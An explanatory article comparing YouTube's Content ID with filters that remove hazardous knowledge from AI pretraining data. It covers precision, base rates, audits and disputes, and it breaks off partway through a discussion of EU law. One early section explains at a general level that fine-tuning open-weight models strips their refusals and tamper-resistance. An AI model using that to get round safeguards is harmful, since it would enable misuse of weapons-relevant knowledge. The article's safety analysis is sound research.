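# What automated copyright matching teaches about filtering hazardous knowledge from AI training data

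## Two kinds of filter and how their errors are counted

A hazard filter removes material about dangerous capabilities, such as weapons biology or cyberattack, from the data an AI developer uses to train a model. Developers have only recently begun to publish results from such filters, but copyright enforcement has used a similar tool for longer. YouTube started experimenting with automatic monitoring of uploads in 2006, according to *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020). Content ID, the system that grew out of those experiments, has a long record of mistaken claims, gaming and appeals. Both kinds of filter sort enormous amounts of material with little human review, and both make mistakes at that scale. But they reach their decisions in different ways, and this affects which lessons carry over from one to the other.

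### Why developers filter before training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains a broad base of information from this data. If the data included virology papers, the model may be better able to help with harmful work in biology. Later stages of training are smaller and mostly refine how the model uses the information it has gained.

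Developers apply most safeguards during or after those later stages. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate software, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These measures are meant to keep users from reaching the knowledge, but they leave it in the model. They can work, though imperfectly, while the model runs only on the developer's servers.

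This approach mostly fails for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Whoever has the parameters can run the model without the screening software and can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make models resist such tampering and concludes that several hundred fine-tuning steps (small successive updates to the parameters), or fewer, consistently undo them. The developer cannot fix this by withdrawing the model, because copies stay on other people's machines.

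Another option is to remove the knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning. Existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content completely without impairing other abilities, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report from the AI company Anthropic (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Filtering avoids this problem by keeping the material out of the training data. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the O'Brien experiments, argues in its *Deep Ignorance* summary post that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a request.

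The evidence so far supports this, although estimates of the advantage differ. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises two sets of experiments as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning compute to undo. At least one large developer, OpenAI, has used the method on an open-weight release. It reported in the *gpt oss* model card that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing its filters from GPT-4o.

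Supporters of filtering acknowledge its limits. EleutherAI does not expect a filtered model to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of high-quality hazardous data, but hopes to stop people who have little of it. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. And when filtering removes dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, vaccine researchers lose it along with attackers. For models that stay on a company's servers, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. Developers can't restrict an open-weight model to trusted users in this way, because anyone can download it.

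Finding a filter's mistakes before training starts also matters because they are harder to correct afterward. A platform can restore a wrongly blocked video the same afternoon, but a developer who discovers after months of pretraining that the filter removed half the microbiology textbooks has to teach the model that material in a later stage or pay for another run.

### Matching and classifying

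Copyright systems like Content ID work by matching. A rights holder supplies a reference file, a copy of the work to be protected. The system reduces this file to a fingerprint, a signature that is much smaller than the recording and much quicker to compare. It then computes a fingerprint for every upload and looks for a match in its database of reference fingerprints. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, reduces the task to one question: "Have I seen this image, audio, or video before?"

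A cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel of an image changes, so it catches only exact copies. Copyright systems need a perceptual fingerprint, which records features a person would notice, such as which frequencies sound at which moment in a song. Similar recordings then have similar fingerprints, and the operator sets a threshold for how much two fingerprints can differ and still count as a match.

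This design cannot find a work that is missing from the database, but it answers a narrow question that people can check by playing the two recordings side by side. A correct match may still not justify acting on the upload, which could be a parody, or a review that quotes ten seconds of a song under fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Gorwa and colleagues point out that better fingerprints do not necessarily make a system better at evaluating infringement.

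A hazard filter could use matching to remove documents that someone has already listed, but matching would miss most of what the developer is worried about, including papers nobody has catalogued, forum posts, translations and summaries. The filter therefore has to classify documents. Developers usually collect examples that people or other models have labelled "hazardous" or "harmless" and train a classifier on them. The classifier scores how likely each new document is to be hazardous, and the filter removes everything above a threshold. Older systems used lists of forbidden words, and some hazard filters still use them as a first pass. Word lists take little compute, but they ignore context.

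The category of hazardous data is open-ended, which makes the comparison with copyright less exact. A reviewer can compare an upload with a song, but there is no equivalent reference for checking whether a document is hazardous. Bengio and colleagues note that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context, and that the many languages of internet text make filtering harder. A hazard filter also combines recognition and judgement in a single score, whereas in a copyright dispute one can separate them and say that the system recognised the song correctly but the claim was wrong. Researchers grade the filter against labels that people have assigned, and two biologists may well label the same paper differently.

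The boundary between matching and classification is somewhat blurred. Gorwa and colleagues give the example of photographs taken milliseconds apart, which are technically different images but which a matching system should probably treat as the same. A matching system behaves more like a classifier as its threshold for a match gets looser.

### The measures

Whichever design it uses, a filter that sorts items into "remove" and "keep" can produce four outcomes. It can remove a hazardous item (a true positive, TP), remove a harmless one (a false positive, FP), keep a hazardous one (a false negative, FN) or keep a harmless one (a true negative, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

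- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that the filter should have flagged.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flagged.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (all items), the share of everything that belongs to the category sought.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low.

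Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues, for example, tuned their filter's threshold to set the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many harmless items get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the difference with a classifier that has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. When 10 of 20 items are positive, it flags 6 correctly and 4 wrongly, so its precision is 0.6. When only 5 of the 20 are positive, it flags 3 correctly and 6 wrongly. Its precision drops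 to 0.33, even though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, because there are fewer positives to find and more negatives to flag by mistake.

### An illustrative corpus of a billion documents

As an illustration, suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, and a filter with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
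| Hazardous (100,000) | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless (999,900,000) | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 |

The filter catches 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000. It also removes about 10 million harmless ones, so its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is 95,000 out of 10,094,000, or about 0.9%.

The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is:

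precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on f. Raising recall from 95% to 100% moves precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces wrongful removals to about 100,000 and raises precision to about 49%. To reach 90% precision, the filter could remove only about one in every 95,000 harmless documents.

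This is an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real break-ins. Even a detector that caught every one of them would need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and he expected a security officer who gets too many false alarms to start ignoring all of them. A hazard filter deletes documents without an officer checking its alarms, so nobody notices its false positives unless the developer samples what was deleted.

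The harm from 0.9% precision depends on which documents the filter wrongly removes. A model can probably do without a random ten million documents, which is only 1% of the corpus, but the losses are unlikely to be random. A classifier trained to spot weapons biology will tend to make its mistakes on ordinary biology. If harmless biology made up 1% of the corpus and all the false positives fell there, the filter would remove the entire subject, yet its overall false-positive rate would still be 1%. A developer therefore needs to know the false-positive rate within neighbouring fields as well as the overall rate.

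The result also depends heavily on the assumed base rate, and broader categories are much more common than 1 in 10,000. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label samples from Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages. The model put 4.1% of the pages in toxic categories, with 0.82% under illegal activities. At a base rate of 0.82%, the same filter would have a precision of about 44%. Weapons knowledge is far narrower than either category, so a much lower base rate seems reasonable, but 1 in 10,000 remains an assumption.

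Headline scores can hide all of this, and accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the most misleading. Shenkman and colleagues call figures such as "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless for rare content, since a program that flags nothing can achieve them. In the corpus above, flagging nothing would be 99.99% accurate, while the filter that catches 95,000 hazardous documents is only 99.0% accurate.

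F1 is better, but it still depends on the mix of documents in the test set because it includes precision. A classifier might score 96% on both precision and recall on a test set that is half hazardous. Out of 100 hazardous and 100 harmless documents, it would flag 96 of the hazardous ones and 4 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 4%. On the billion-document corpus, it would catch 96,000 hazardous documents and remove about 40 million harmless ones. Precision would fall from 96% to about 0.24%, and F1 from 0.96 to about 0.005.

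Chen and colleagues report a similar score, an F1 of 0.96, for their best classifier, measured on documents that a language model wrote for the test. The 0.24% is not an estimate for Anthropic's filter, which used a different classifier and an adjustable threshold. But the figure shows that an F1 score is a poor guide to a filter's precision on real data unless the reader also knows the base rate in both the test set and the corpus. Recall and the false-positive rate transfer better if the test documents resemble the real ones, but documents written by a language model may not.

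We therefore need the copyright cases and the filtering experiments to learn how accurate real filters are on the material they face, and what happens when someone rewords a text or alters a recording without changing its substance. Outsiders may be unable to check the results, especially for hazard filters. Shenkman and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the contents of a fingerprint database without the reference files, and that keeping those files raises legal and ethical concerns when the material is objectionable. Publishing everything a hazard filter removed would let others count its mistakes, but it would also release the hazardous documents.

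## YouTube's Content ID: how it matches and how often it is right

YouTube has published regular figures on Content ID since late 2021, so outsiders know how many claims it makes, but they know much less about how many are right. An independent audit found that the matching technology was advanced but that the system still made a great many mistakes, mainly because of who can use it and what those users say they own.

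### From reference file to claim

A rights holder, such as a record label, begins by sending YouTube a reference file for each work. It also sends metadata, including a title and details of ownership. Ownership can vary by country, since a distributor might own a film in France and have no rights to it in Japan. Under YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID*, the minimum for a sound recording is the title, artist and record label, and for a sports broadcast it is the team names and the date. This lets an uploader see what a claim is about and who made it, but it doesn't prove that the claimant owns the work.

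The rights holder also chooses what happens when Content ID finds a copy. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* lists three options: block the video, monetise it by running advertisements (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader), or leave it up and track its viewing figures. The choice can differ by country, so a label may run advertisements on a video in one country and block it in another.

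YouTube computes a fingerprint of the reference file and scans uploads for matching content, even if it is only a segment of a video. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the policy that the rights holder selected in advance. In doubtful cases, according to YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023, the system sometimes puts a potential claim in a queue, where it has no effect until someone reviews it.

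One video can attract several claims, because different companies may own different segments of it, or the same song in different countries. A sound recording and the underlying composition are also separate works, often with separate owners. If those owners have chosen different policies, YouTube applies the most restrictive one, according to its *Content ID for music partners*. A songwriter's publisher can therefore have a video blocked even if the record label chose to collect advertising revenue from it.

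YouTube's own rules can also override the rights holder's choice. Since October 2024, YouTube has treated new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts, its short-video format. It blocks any Short longer than a minute that has an active claim, even if the rights holder only asked to track the video.

### How an audio fingerprint survives noise and compression

A phone video of a birthday party with a song playing in the background has very different audio from the file the label supplied. The phone's microphone has changed the sound, people are talking over it, and software has compressed it at least once. A fingerprint has to match the song despite these changes and still distinguish it from millions of others.

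YouTube does not publish its algorithm in detail, but a well-known design, familiar from the song-recognition app Shazam, shows how this is possible. It has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into short overlapping slices and measure how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a map of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other.
2. Keep only the peaks, the points that are louder than everything around them, and discard the rest.
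3. Pair each peak with a few of its neighbours. For each pair, store the two frequencies and the time between them. These three numbers make a compact code that a computer can look up very quickly.
4. Look up every code from the upload in the database. When a code also occurs in a reference file, subtract its time in the upload from its time in the reference. If the upload really contains the song, a large number of codes will give the same difference. Accidental matches give differences scattered all over the place.

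Most everyday damage to a recording leaves many of the peaks in place. Turning the volume down lowers all of them together. Compression formats such as MP3 mainly discard detail that listeners would barely notice, and the loudest points are the least likely to be removed. Background talk adds new peaks and drowns out some old ones, but it doesn't move the ones that remain.

The design can also work when noise removes most of a clip's peaks. Suppose that a clip would produce 1,000 codes under perfect conditions, and that noise removes 70% of its peaks. A code survives only if both of its peaks do, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time if the losses are independent. That leaves about 90 codes that agree on a single time difference. The wrong song is very unlikely to produce that much agreement by chance.

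This design declares a match when the number of codes that agree reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches shorter and noisier clips but also produces more coincidental matches. In its account of the matching technology, YouTube attributes missed matches to very brief uses of a work and to uploaders who deliberately alter their videos. It adds that the system must find altered copies without also matching works that are merely similar.

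A cover version is a new recording with its own peaks, so Content ID also looks for matching compositions. YouTube told music publishers in a blog post that the system could identify their songwriters' work in both original recordings and covers. According to Making Music's *YouTube content claims*, a guide for amateur musicians, the system compares pitches and the overall shape of the melody, and still works after small changes in rhythm or pitch.

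This makes melody matching more useful but also more prone to confusion. Two pianists who play the same piece by Satie will produce much the same melody, and both are entitled to because the piece is out of copyright. Each still owns the recording of their own performance. The first reason for mistaken claims listed in Incompetech's *Demystifying the YouTube Claims Process*, a composer's guide, is that a public-domain composition sounds a lot like someone's copyrighted recording. A system could correctly find the same piece in both performances and still wrongly conclude that one pianist had copied the other's recording.

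### Who can make claims, and how many they make

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, up 14% from the year before, according to YouTube's latest transparency report, as cited in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. This is about 79 claims a second. Spending one minute checking each claim would take around 21,000 full-time workers.

Almost all Content ID claims are made without a person checking them first. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rights holders made only 0.31% of that year's claims by hand, so more than 99% were automatic. Coverage of 2025 gives a similar number, 99.48%, but that is Content ID's share of all copyright actions on YouTube, including removal requests that people submit through a web form.

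Few organisations make these claims. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, making an average of roughly 560,000 claims each. By comparison, 295,531 rights holders sent removal requests through the standard web form. The number with access to Content ID has fallen from over 9,000 at the end of 2022, while the number of claims has grown. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* gives a total of 722 million claims for the first half of 2021, well below the current pace.

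YouTube deliberately restricts access to Content ID. According to its operations guide, applicants must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that YouTube's users frequently upload. Studios, record labels and collecting societies (organisations that collect royalties for many musicians) tend to qualify, while an individual musician usually has to go through a company that manages rights for others. YouTube also reviews existing partners and can move them to a less powerful tool.

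The main reason is that one bad reference file can produce claims against thousands of videos, as YouTube warned in its report for the second half of 2022. A false request on the web form usually affects one video or a handful.

More than 3 million channels had access to YouTube's Copyright Match Tool by the end of 2023. It uses the same matching technology as Content ID, but it mostly shows rights holders a list of possible copies and leaves them to decide whether to ask for a removal. YouTube is evidently comfortable letting millions of people find matches, but it trusts only a few thousand organisations to have the system act on them automatically.

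Over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025 led to monetisation, so the video stayed up and the rights holder earned money from it. This makes a wrong claim less drastic than a wrong deletion, though the uploader can still lose income. A hazard filter that removes documents has no similar option between keeping a document and deleting it.

Monetisation may also weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020) points out in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that the platform and the claimant both profit when a claim leads to advertising, and he cites an estimate that YouTube keeps around 40 to 50% of the money. He argues that users lose out when their videos make money for someone else even though copyright law would have allowed the use. YouTube has a reason to limit this because it needs people to keep uploading videos, but neither it nor the claimant is directly harmed by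 a wrong claim.

### A correct match can still be a wrong decision

In one widely publicised case that YouTube recounts, a news channel supplied a reference file that included public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other news channels and creators who had used the same footage, and against NASA's own channel.

The fingerprints in this case worked as intended, since the videos did contain the same footage. The error was in the news channel's reference file, which included material the channel didn't own. Better matching would not have helped, and would presumably have found even more videos to claim.

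Something similar happened in 2019 to people who played the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* had featured the game, and the show's video became a reference that resembled the footage players had been posting. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) reports hundreds of takedowns, although neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster, NBC, had wanted to remove players' videos. Techdirt takes this as proof that automated filters can't enforce copyright, but it seems safer to conclude only that the system could not detect that a television programme had borrowed the footage from a game.

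Musicians run into this problem when they license a beat, a ready-made backing track that a producer may sell to many customers. If two singers buy the same beat and one registers her song with Content ID, her reference file will contain the beat, and the other singer's song will match it. Both songs are lawful, but the only evidence is in two contracts that Content ID has no access to.

All these cases turn on facts that are missing from the recording. To decide whether a claim is justified, someone would need to know at least the following:

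- who owns the matched part of the reference file, as opposed to the file as a whole;
- whether the uploader has a licence;
- whether the copyright has expired, which can depend on the country;
- whether an exception such as fair use covers this particular use.

Better databases could help with ownership and licences, which are matters of record. Expiry is harder because it depends on dates and on each country's law, but a computer could calculate it in many cases if it had reliable dates. Fair use is harder still, because it depends on factors such as the purpose of the new work, how much of the old one it takes and whether it harms the market for the original. Burk (2019), in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, describes the doctrine as a way of fitting copyright to individual contexts. Fingerprint matching can measure how many seconds of a song appear in a review, but not whether the reviewer needed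 them to make a point.

YouTube deals with these questions mainly by making rights holders responsible for them. Its rules on eligible content require rights holders to have sufficient rights in whatever they claim and to avoid claims that interfere with authorised uses. Its instructions for reference files also require exclusive rights to everything in the file. The party that gains from the claim therefore makes the legal judgement, and makes it only once, when it supplies the file, without considering any particular upload.

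Hazard filters have a similar weakness. If the labelling instructions class all work on a certain virus as hazardous, the classifier may recognise such papers almost perfectly and remove the vaccine research along with the rest. A test that used the same labels would count those removals as correct.

### The upload audit

To measure how often Content ID is right, researchers need uploads for which they already know the correct answer. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand such videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones the system flagged. They report a rate of 45% for both over-enforcement, where a video received a claim it shouldn't have, and under-enforcement, where a video should have received a claim but didn't.

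These error rates are very high for technology that the researchers call advanced. They say the faults are mostly institutional, and they attribute the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, people or companies who claim material they have no right to. Here, too, the system can correctly match an upload to a reference file that should never have been in the database.

The missed videos have a lot to do with who can use Content ID. The audit found that the system enforced major labels' rights more effectively than independent labels' because the majors make more effective use of it. Content ID can't match a work that has no reference file, however good the fingerprinting is. Bechtold and colleagues trace the imbalance primarily to YouTube's access policies. If they are right, opening the system to more rights holders would let YouTube find more genuine copies, but it would also let in more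 bad reference files, which are YouTube's stated reason for limiting access.

The audit also found that Content ID fails to account for regional differences in copyright protection. Rights holders can set a separate policy for every country, but this helps only if they do so accurately. If a label claims worldwide rights to an old recording, Content ID will apply that claim everywhere, including in countries where the copyright has expired.

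The 45% over-enforcement rate is most naturally read as a false-positive rate, meaning that the system flagged 45% of the test videos that should have passed. It is not the share of Content ID's claims that are wrong. That share is one minus precision, so it also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of uploads that deserve a claim.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 uploads if both of the audit's error rates apply, so that the system flags 55% of the videos that deserve a claim and 45% of those that don't.

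| Uploads that deserve a claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share of claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 495 | 45 | 8% |
| 500 | 275 | 225 | 45% |
| 100 | 55 | 405 | 88% |

With the same two error rates, a system's claims could be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on what share of uploads deserve a claim. The two 45% figures match only in the middle row, where exactly half of the uploads deserve one.

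The table doesn't describe YouTube as a whole. Most uploads that deserve no claim are probably things like people's own holiday footage, which contains nothing resembling a reference file, so Content ID can't be flagging 45% of them. An audit of copyright errors has to concentrate on material that could plausibly trigger a claim, so its false-positive rate describes the difficult cases. The same would be true of a hazard filter's false-positive rate within neighbouring fields.

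The total number of claims doesn't give an overall false-positive rate either. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many acceptable videos people uploaded and how many of those received a claim. The 2.5 billion figure counts claims, and one video can receive several. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the claims made in 2025, but this doesn't measure the error rate, because an uploader can leave a wrong claim undisputed.

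Rights holders presumably can't search for videos uploaded in private mode, so the audit tests automatic detection without the manual claims that sometimes supplement it. Manual claims are rare, so leaving them out probably makes little difference to the overall result. It could matter more for popular videos, which someone at a label is more likely to notice.

### What 76.7 million videos add

Removals are easier to observe than errors, because anyone can check whether a video is still online. Gray and Suzor (2020) checked a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos. The data came from 2016 and 2017, according to Copyright EVIDENCE's catalogue entry, *Gray and Suzor (2020)*.

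*Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube*, an earlier conference paper by Gray and Suzor (2019), describes how they built the sample. Every ten seconds, their software requested 50 videos published about a minute before. Two weeks later it checked whether each video was still available and, if not, recorded the reason YouTube displayed. The sample in that paper had 59 million videos, of which 508,406 were unavailable because of a copyright claim. This is about 0.9% of the sample, although the paper gives 1.2%. The count includes some 80,000 videos blocked only in the country where the researchers had their server.

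The full study used a classifier trained to pick out four kinds of video that often cause copyright disputes: full films, sports, gameplay, and tutorials on getting around copy protection. It selected about 13 million videos. Across the whole dataset, deletion by the uploader was the most common reason for removal, followed by account terminations and then Content ID blocks. Formal takedown notices under American copyright law were the least common.

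Removal rates varied widely by category. They were very high for videos associated with film piracy and for sports videos, including short highlights as well as live streams. Gameplay videos mostly stayed up. When one was removed, the claim usually came from the owner of music in it, not from the game's publisher.

Gameplay footage and sports highlights both contain a great deal of copyrighted material, so copying alone can't explain this contrast. Game publishers had largely chosen not to enforce their rights, while sports rights holders had chosen to enforce theirs. Gray and Suzor conclude that this apparently automated process involves substantial discretion, and they stress that it matters who exercises it and why. The software finds the copies, but the outcome for the uploader depends heavily on a policy a company chose.

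The study did not test whether each removal was justified, so it can't provide an error rate. A high removal rate for full films may mean that most of them were pirated. The study also leaves out the most common result of a Content ID claim, in which the video stays online but loses its advertising revenue. Even if the claim was mistaken, the researchers' software would have recorded the video as available two weeks later.

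## Disputes and appeals over copyright claims

YouTube's dispute figures are the closest thing it publishes to an error count. Uploaders disputed about one Content ID claim in 200 in 2025, and about two thirds of those disputes ended in their favour. YouTube finds such figures reassuring, while its critics think they mostly show how risky it is to dispute a claim. Much of this disagreement comes from the dispute procedure.

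### From dispute to counter-notice

The claimant decides the first two rounds because, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, YouTube can't settle questions of ownership, licensing or fair use itself. A persistent uploader can eventually make the claimant choose between going to court and letting the video go back up, but the uploader's risks grow along the way.

| Step | Claimant's time to answer | Claimant's options | What the uploader risks |
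|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | Release the claim, reinstate it, let it lapse, or file a removal request | Removal of the video and a copyright strike, if the claimant files a valid request |
| Appeal | 7 days | Release the claim, let it lapse, or file a removal request | The same, but the claimant can no longer simply reinstate the claim |
| Counter-notice | 10 US business days | Show evidence of legal action, or let the video return | A lawsuit from a claimant who now has the uploader's name and address |

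A removal request is a formal notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that shields platforms from liability if they take down infringing material when a rights holder notifies them. A valid removal request leads to a strike, unlike a Content ID claim. YouTube's *Copyright strike basics* explains that a strike expires after 90 days, though a first-time offender must also complete a short course on copyright. After three strikes, YouTube can close the account and any associated channels. It then removes all the account's videos and bars its owner from creating new channels.

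The claimant can file a removal request at any point, so even a first dispute carries some risk of a strike. Uploaders can't withdraw a dispute, but they can cancel an appeal and avoid the strike if the claimant schedules the removal for a week later. The claim then stays on the video, and YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* warns that nobody can appeal the same claim twice. Uploaders whose videos are blocked can skip the dispute and appeal immediately, which saves up to 30 days.

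A counter-notice is a legal document. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, uploaders must give their full name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of an American federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. YouTube must share the notice with the claimant, although a lawyer can file it for an uploader who wants privacy. But YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter-notices that uploaders filed over removals in the second half of 2023. It rejected 75.8% because they lacked required details or didn't explain the uploader's right to the material.

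Waiting to dispute a claim can also cost the uploader money. If both sides want to run ads, YouTube holds the revenue during a dispute and pays the winner. According to *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, YouTube holds revenue from the start of the claim if the uploader disputes within five days, and otherwise from the day of the dispute.

### The figures in millions

TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Those wins removed about 8.7 million claims and left 4.2 million in place after the first round. The other 2.49 billion claims went undisputed. About 75% of appeals succeeded. Of the 10,698 claims that reached the counter-notice stage, fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

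Claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes in the second half of 2023, and uploaders appealed only 6% of the rejections, according to the flow chart in YouTube's report for that period. Uploaders filed 179,008 appeals in all, including those that skipped the dispute stage, and 54% succeeded. Most of the failed appeals ended when the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Only 13,486 ended in a formal removal, and uploaders answered 2,996 of these with a counter-notice.

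We can't calculate Content ID's precision from these numbers. Even if the 8.7 million successful disputes in 2025 were exactly the disputed claims that were wrong, precision would depend on how many wronged uploaders disputed. If all of them did, 0.35% of all claims were wrong and precision was 99.65%. If only one in ten did, 3.5% of claims were wrong, and if one in a hundred did, about 35% were. Choosing between these estimates requires other evidence about how often wronged uploaders dispute.

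The 8.7 million figure is uncertain because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favour if the claimant lets the 30 days run out. Some of those claims may have been valid, but the owner didn't think a video with 200 views was worth the trouble. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study by Berkowitz (2023) of 29 disputed claims, in which rights holders released 8 and let the other 21 lapse. A study this small can't establish the ratio for millions of disputes, but it suggests that lapses could be a large part of the total.

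A rejected dispute is no better as evidence that the claim was right, since the claimant was judging its own case.

### Why wronged uploaders might not dispute

YouTube acknowledges that disputes are rare but says its process "provides real recourse" for uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material. The high success rate of disputes gives this some support. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait should count as a win for the uploader, but notes that claimants evidently don't reject every dispute automatically, though many people believe they do.

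The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, thinks the low dispute rate mainly reflects fear. It says a dispute can lead to a removal request, which leads to a strike, and a creator with enough strikes loses the channel. Since no other platform offers a comparable audience, people who make videos for a living can't risk disputing a claim. One music reviewer told EFF that he accepts every claim and loses most or all of the direct income from his videos, because the alternative is months of fighting.

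Studies of creators' videos have found repeated complaints about false copyright claims and the process for disputing them. *Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021) analysed 144 YouTube videos in which creators talked about copyright. Creators described false claims in 57 of them, and in 24 they said disputing was pointless because the claimant decides the outcome. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examined 135 later complaint videos. False claims came up in 115 and problems with the appeal system in 46. Some creators regarded the counter-notice as "self-doxxing", because it gives their home address to someone who may be harassing them.

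Fear of claims also leads some people to hold back lawful work. *Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) draws on a 2017 survey of 2,376 people, which a fan organisation distributed to its community. Authors Alliance's *The Missing Stakeholder of DMCA 512* (2020) summarises the survey, reporting both improper takedowns and this chilling effect.

These studies can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The videos came from keyword searches for terms such as "copyright strike", so the samples consist of people who had a complaint and posted about it, and the survey reached people who already cared about fan works. The studies do show that some creators who believe a claim is false decide not to dispute it, so the dispute rate is not a reliable measure of the error rate.

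Low stakes may discourage disputes more than fear does. Most claims only redirect advertising money, and someone who posts a birthday video would not have earned any anyway. They lose almost nothing from a wrong claim, so they have little reason to contest it. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through YouTube's public web form in 2025, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap is probably due to more abuse of the web form, but a removal also takes down the video and brings a strike, so the uploader has more to gain from contesting it.

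Wrong claims tend to persist when nobody disputes them. Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube doesn't ask rights holders when a copyright expires, so it relies mainly on disputes to find claims on works that have entered the public domain. Their upload audit found many wrong claims because it tested videos directly instead of waiting for complaints.

### A sample of takedown notices

The same approach works for takedown notices if researchers can get them. Google sends copies of the notices it receives to Lumen, a public archive. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) used the archive to study more than 108 million removal requests from a six-month period in 2013. Almost all of the requests were for links in Google's search results, and rights holders or their agents had sent many of them with automated tools.

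The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, and reviewers compared each one with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of cases, the material plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed it was, which would come to about 4.5 million requests in the full set. Overall, 28.4% of requests raised clear questions about their validity, including these mismatches, requests that described the work too vaguely to check, and requests against material with a plausible fair-use defence.

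A court might have upheld many of the questionable requests. The reviewers also had only the notice and whatever was still online, so they couldn't see private licences. These percentages apply to search links in 2013 and can't be assumed to hold for Content ID. But the study measured how common questionable requests were without relying on complaints, and a sample of fewer than 2,000 was large enough to estimate the 28.4% to within about two percentage points.

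### What European law requires of upload filters

YouTube designed its dispute procedure around American law and its own contracts, and can also limit the procedure by contract. Kaye and Gray quote a YouTube notice that agreements with some music owners may make appeals and counter-notices unavailable. The European Union has legislated protections for uploaders.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts" to obtain licences and to keep out works that rights holders have identified to them. They must also act quickly on notices and try to prevent the same work from reappearing. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts on preventing uploads, arguing that they would force platforms to filter and would therefore violate freedom of expression. The court ruled on the case, *Poland v Parliament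 and Council* (C-401/19), in 2022. It agreed that platforms with very large numbers of uploads would have to use automatic filters and that this restricts expression, but it upheld Article 17 because of the safeguards around it:

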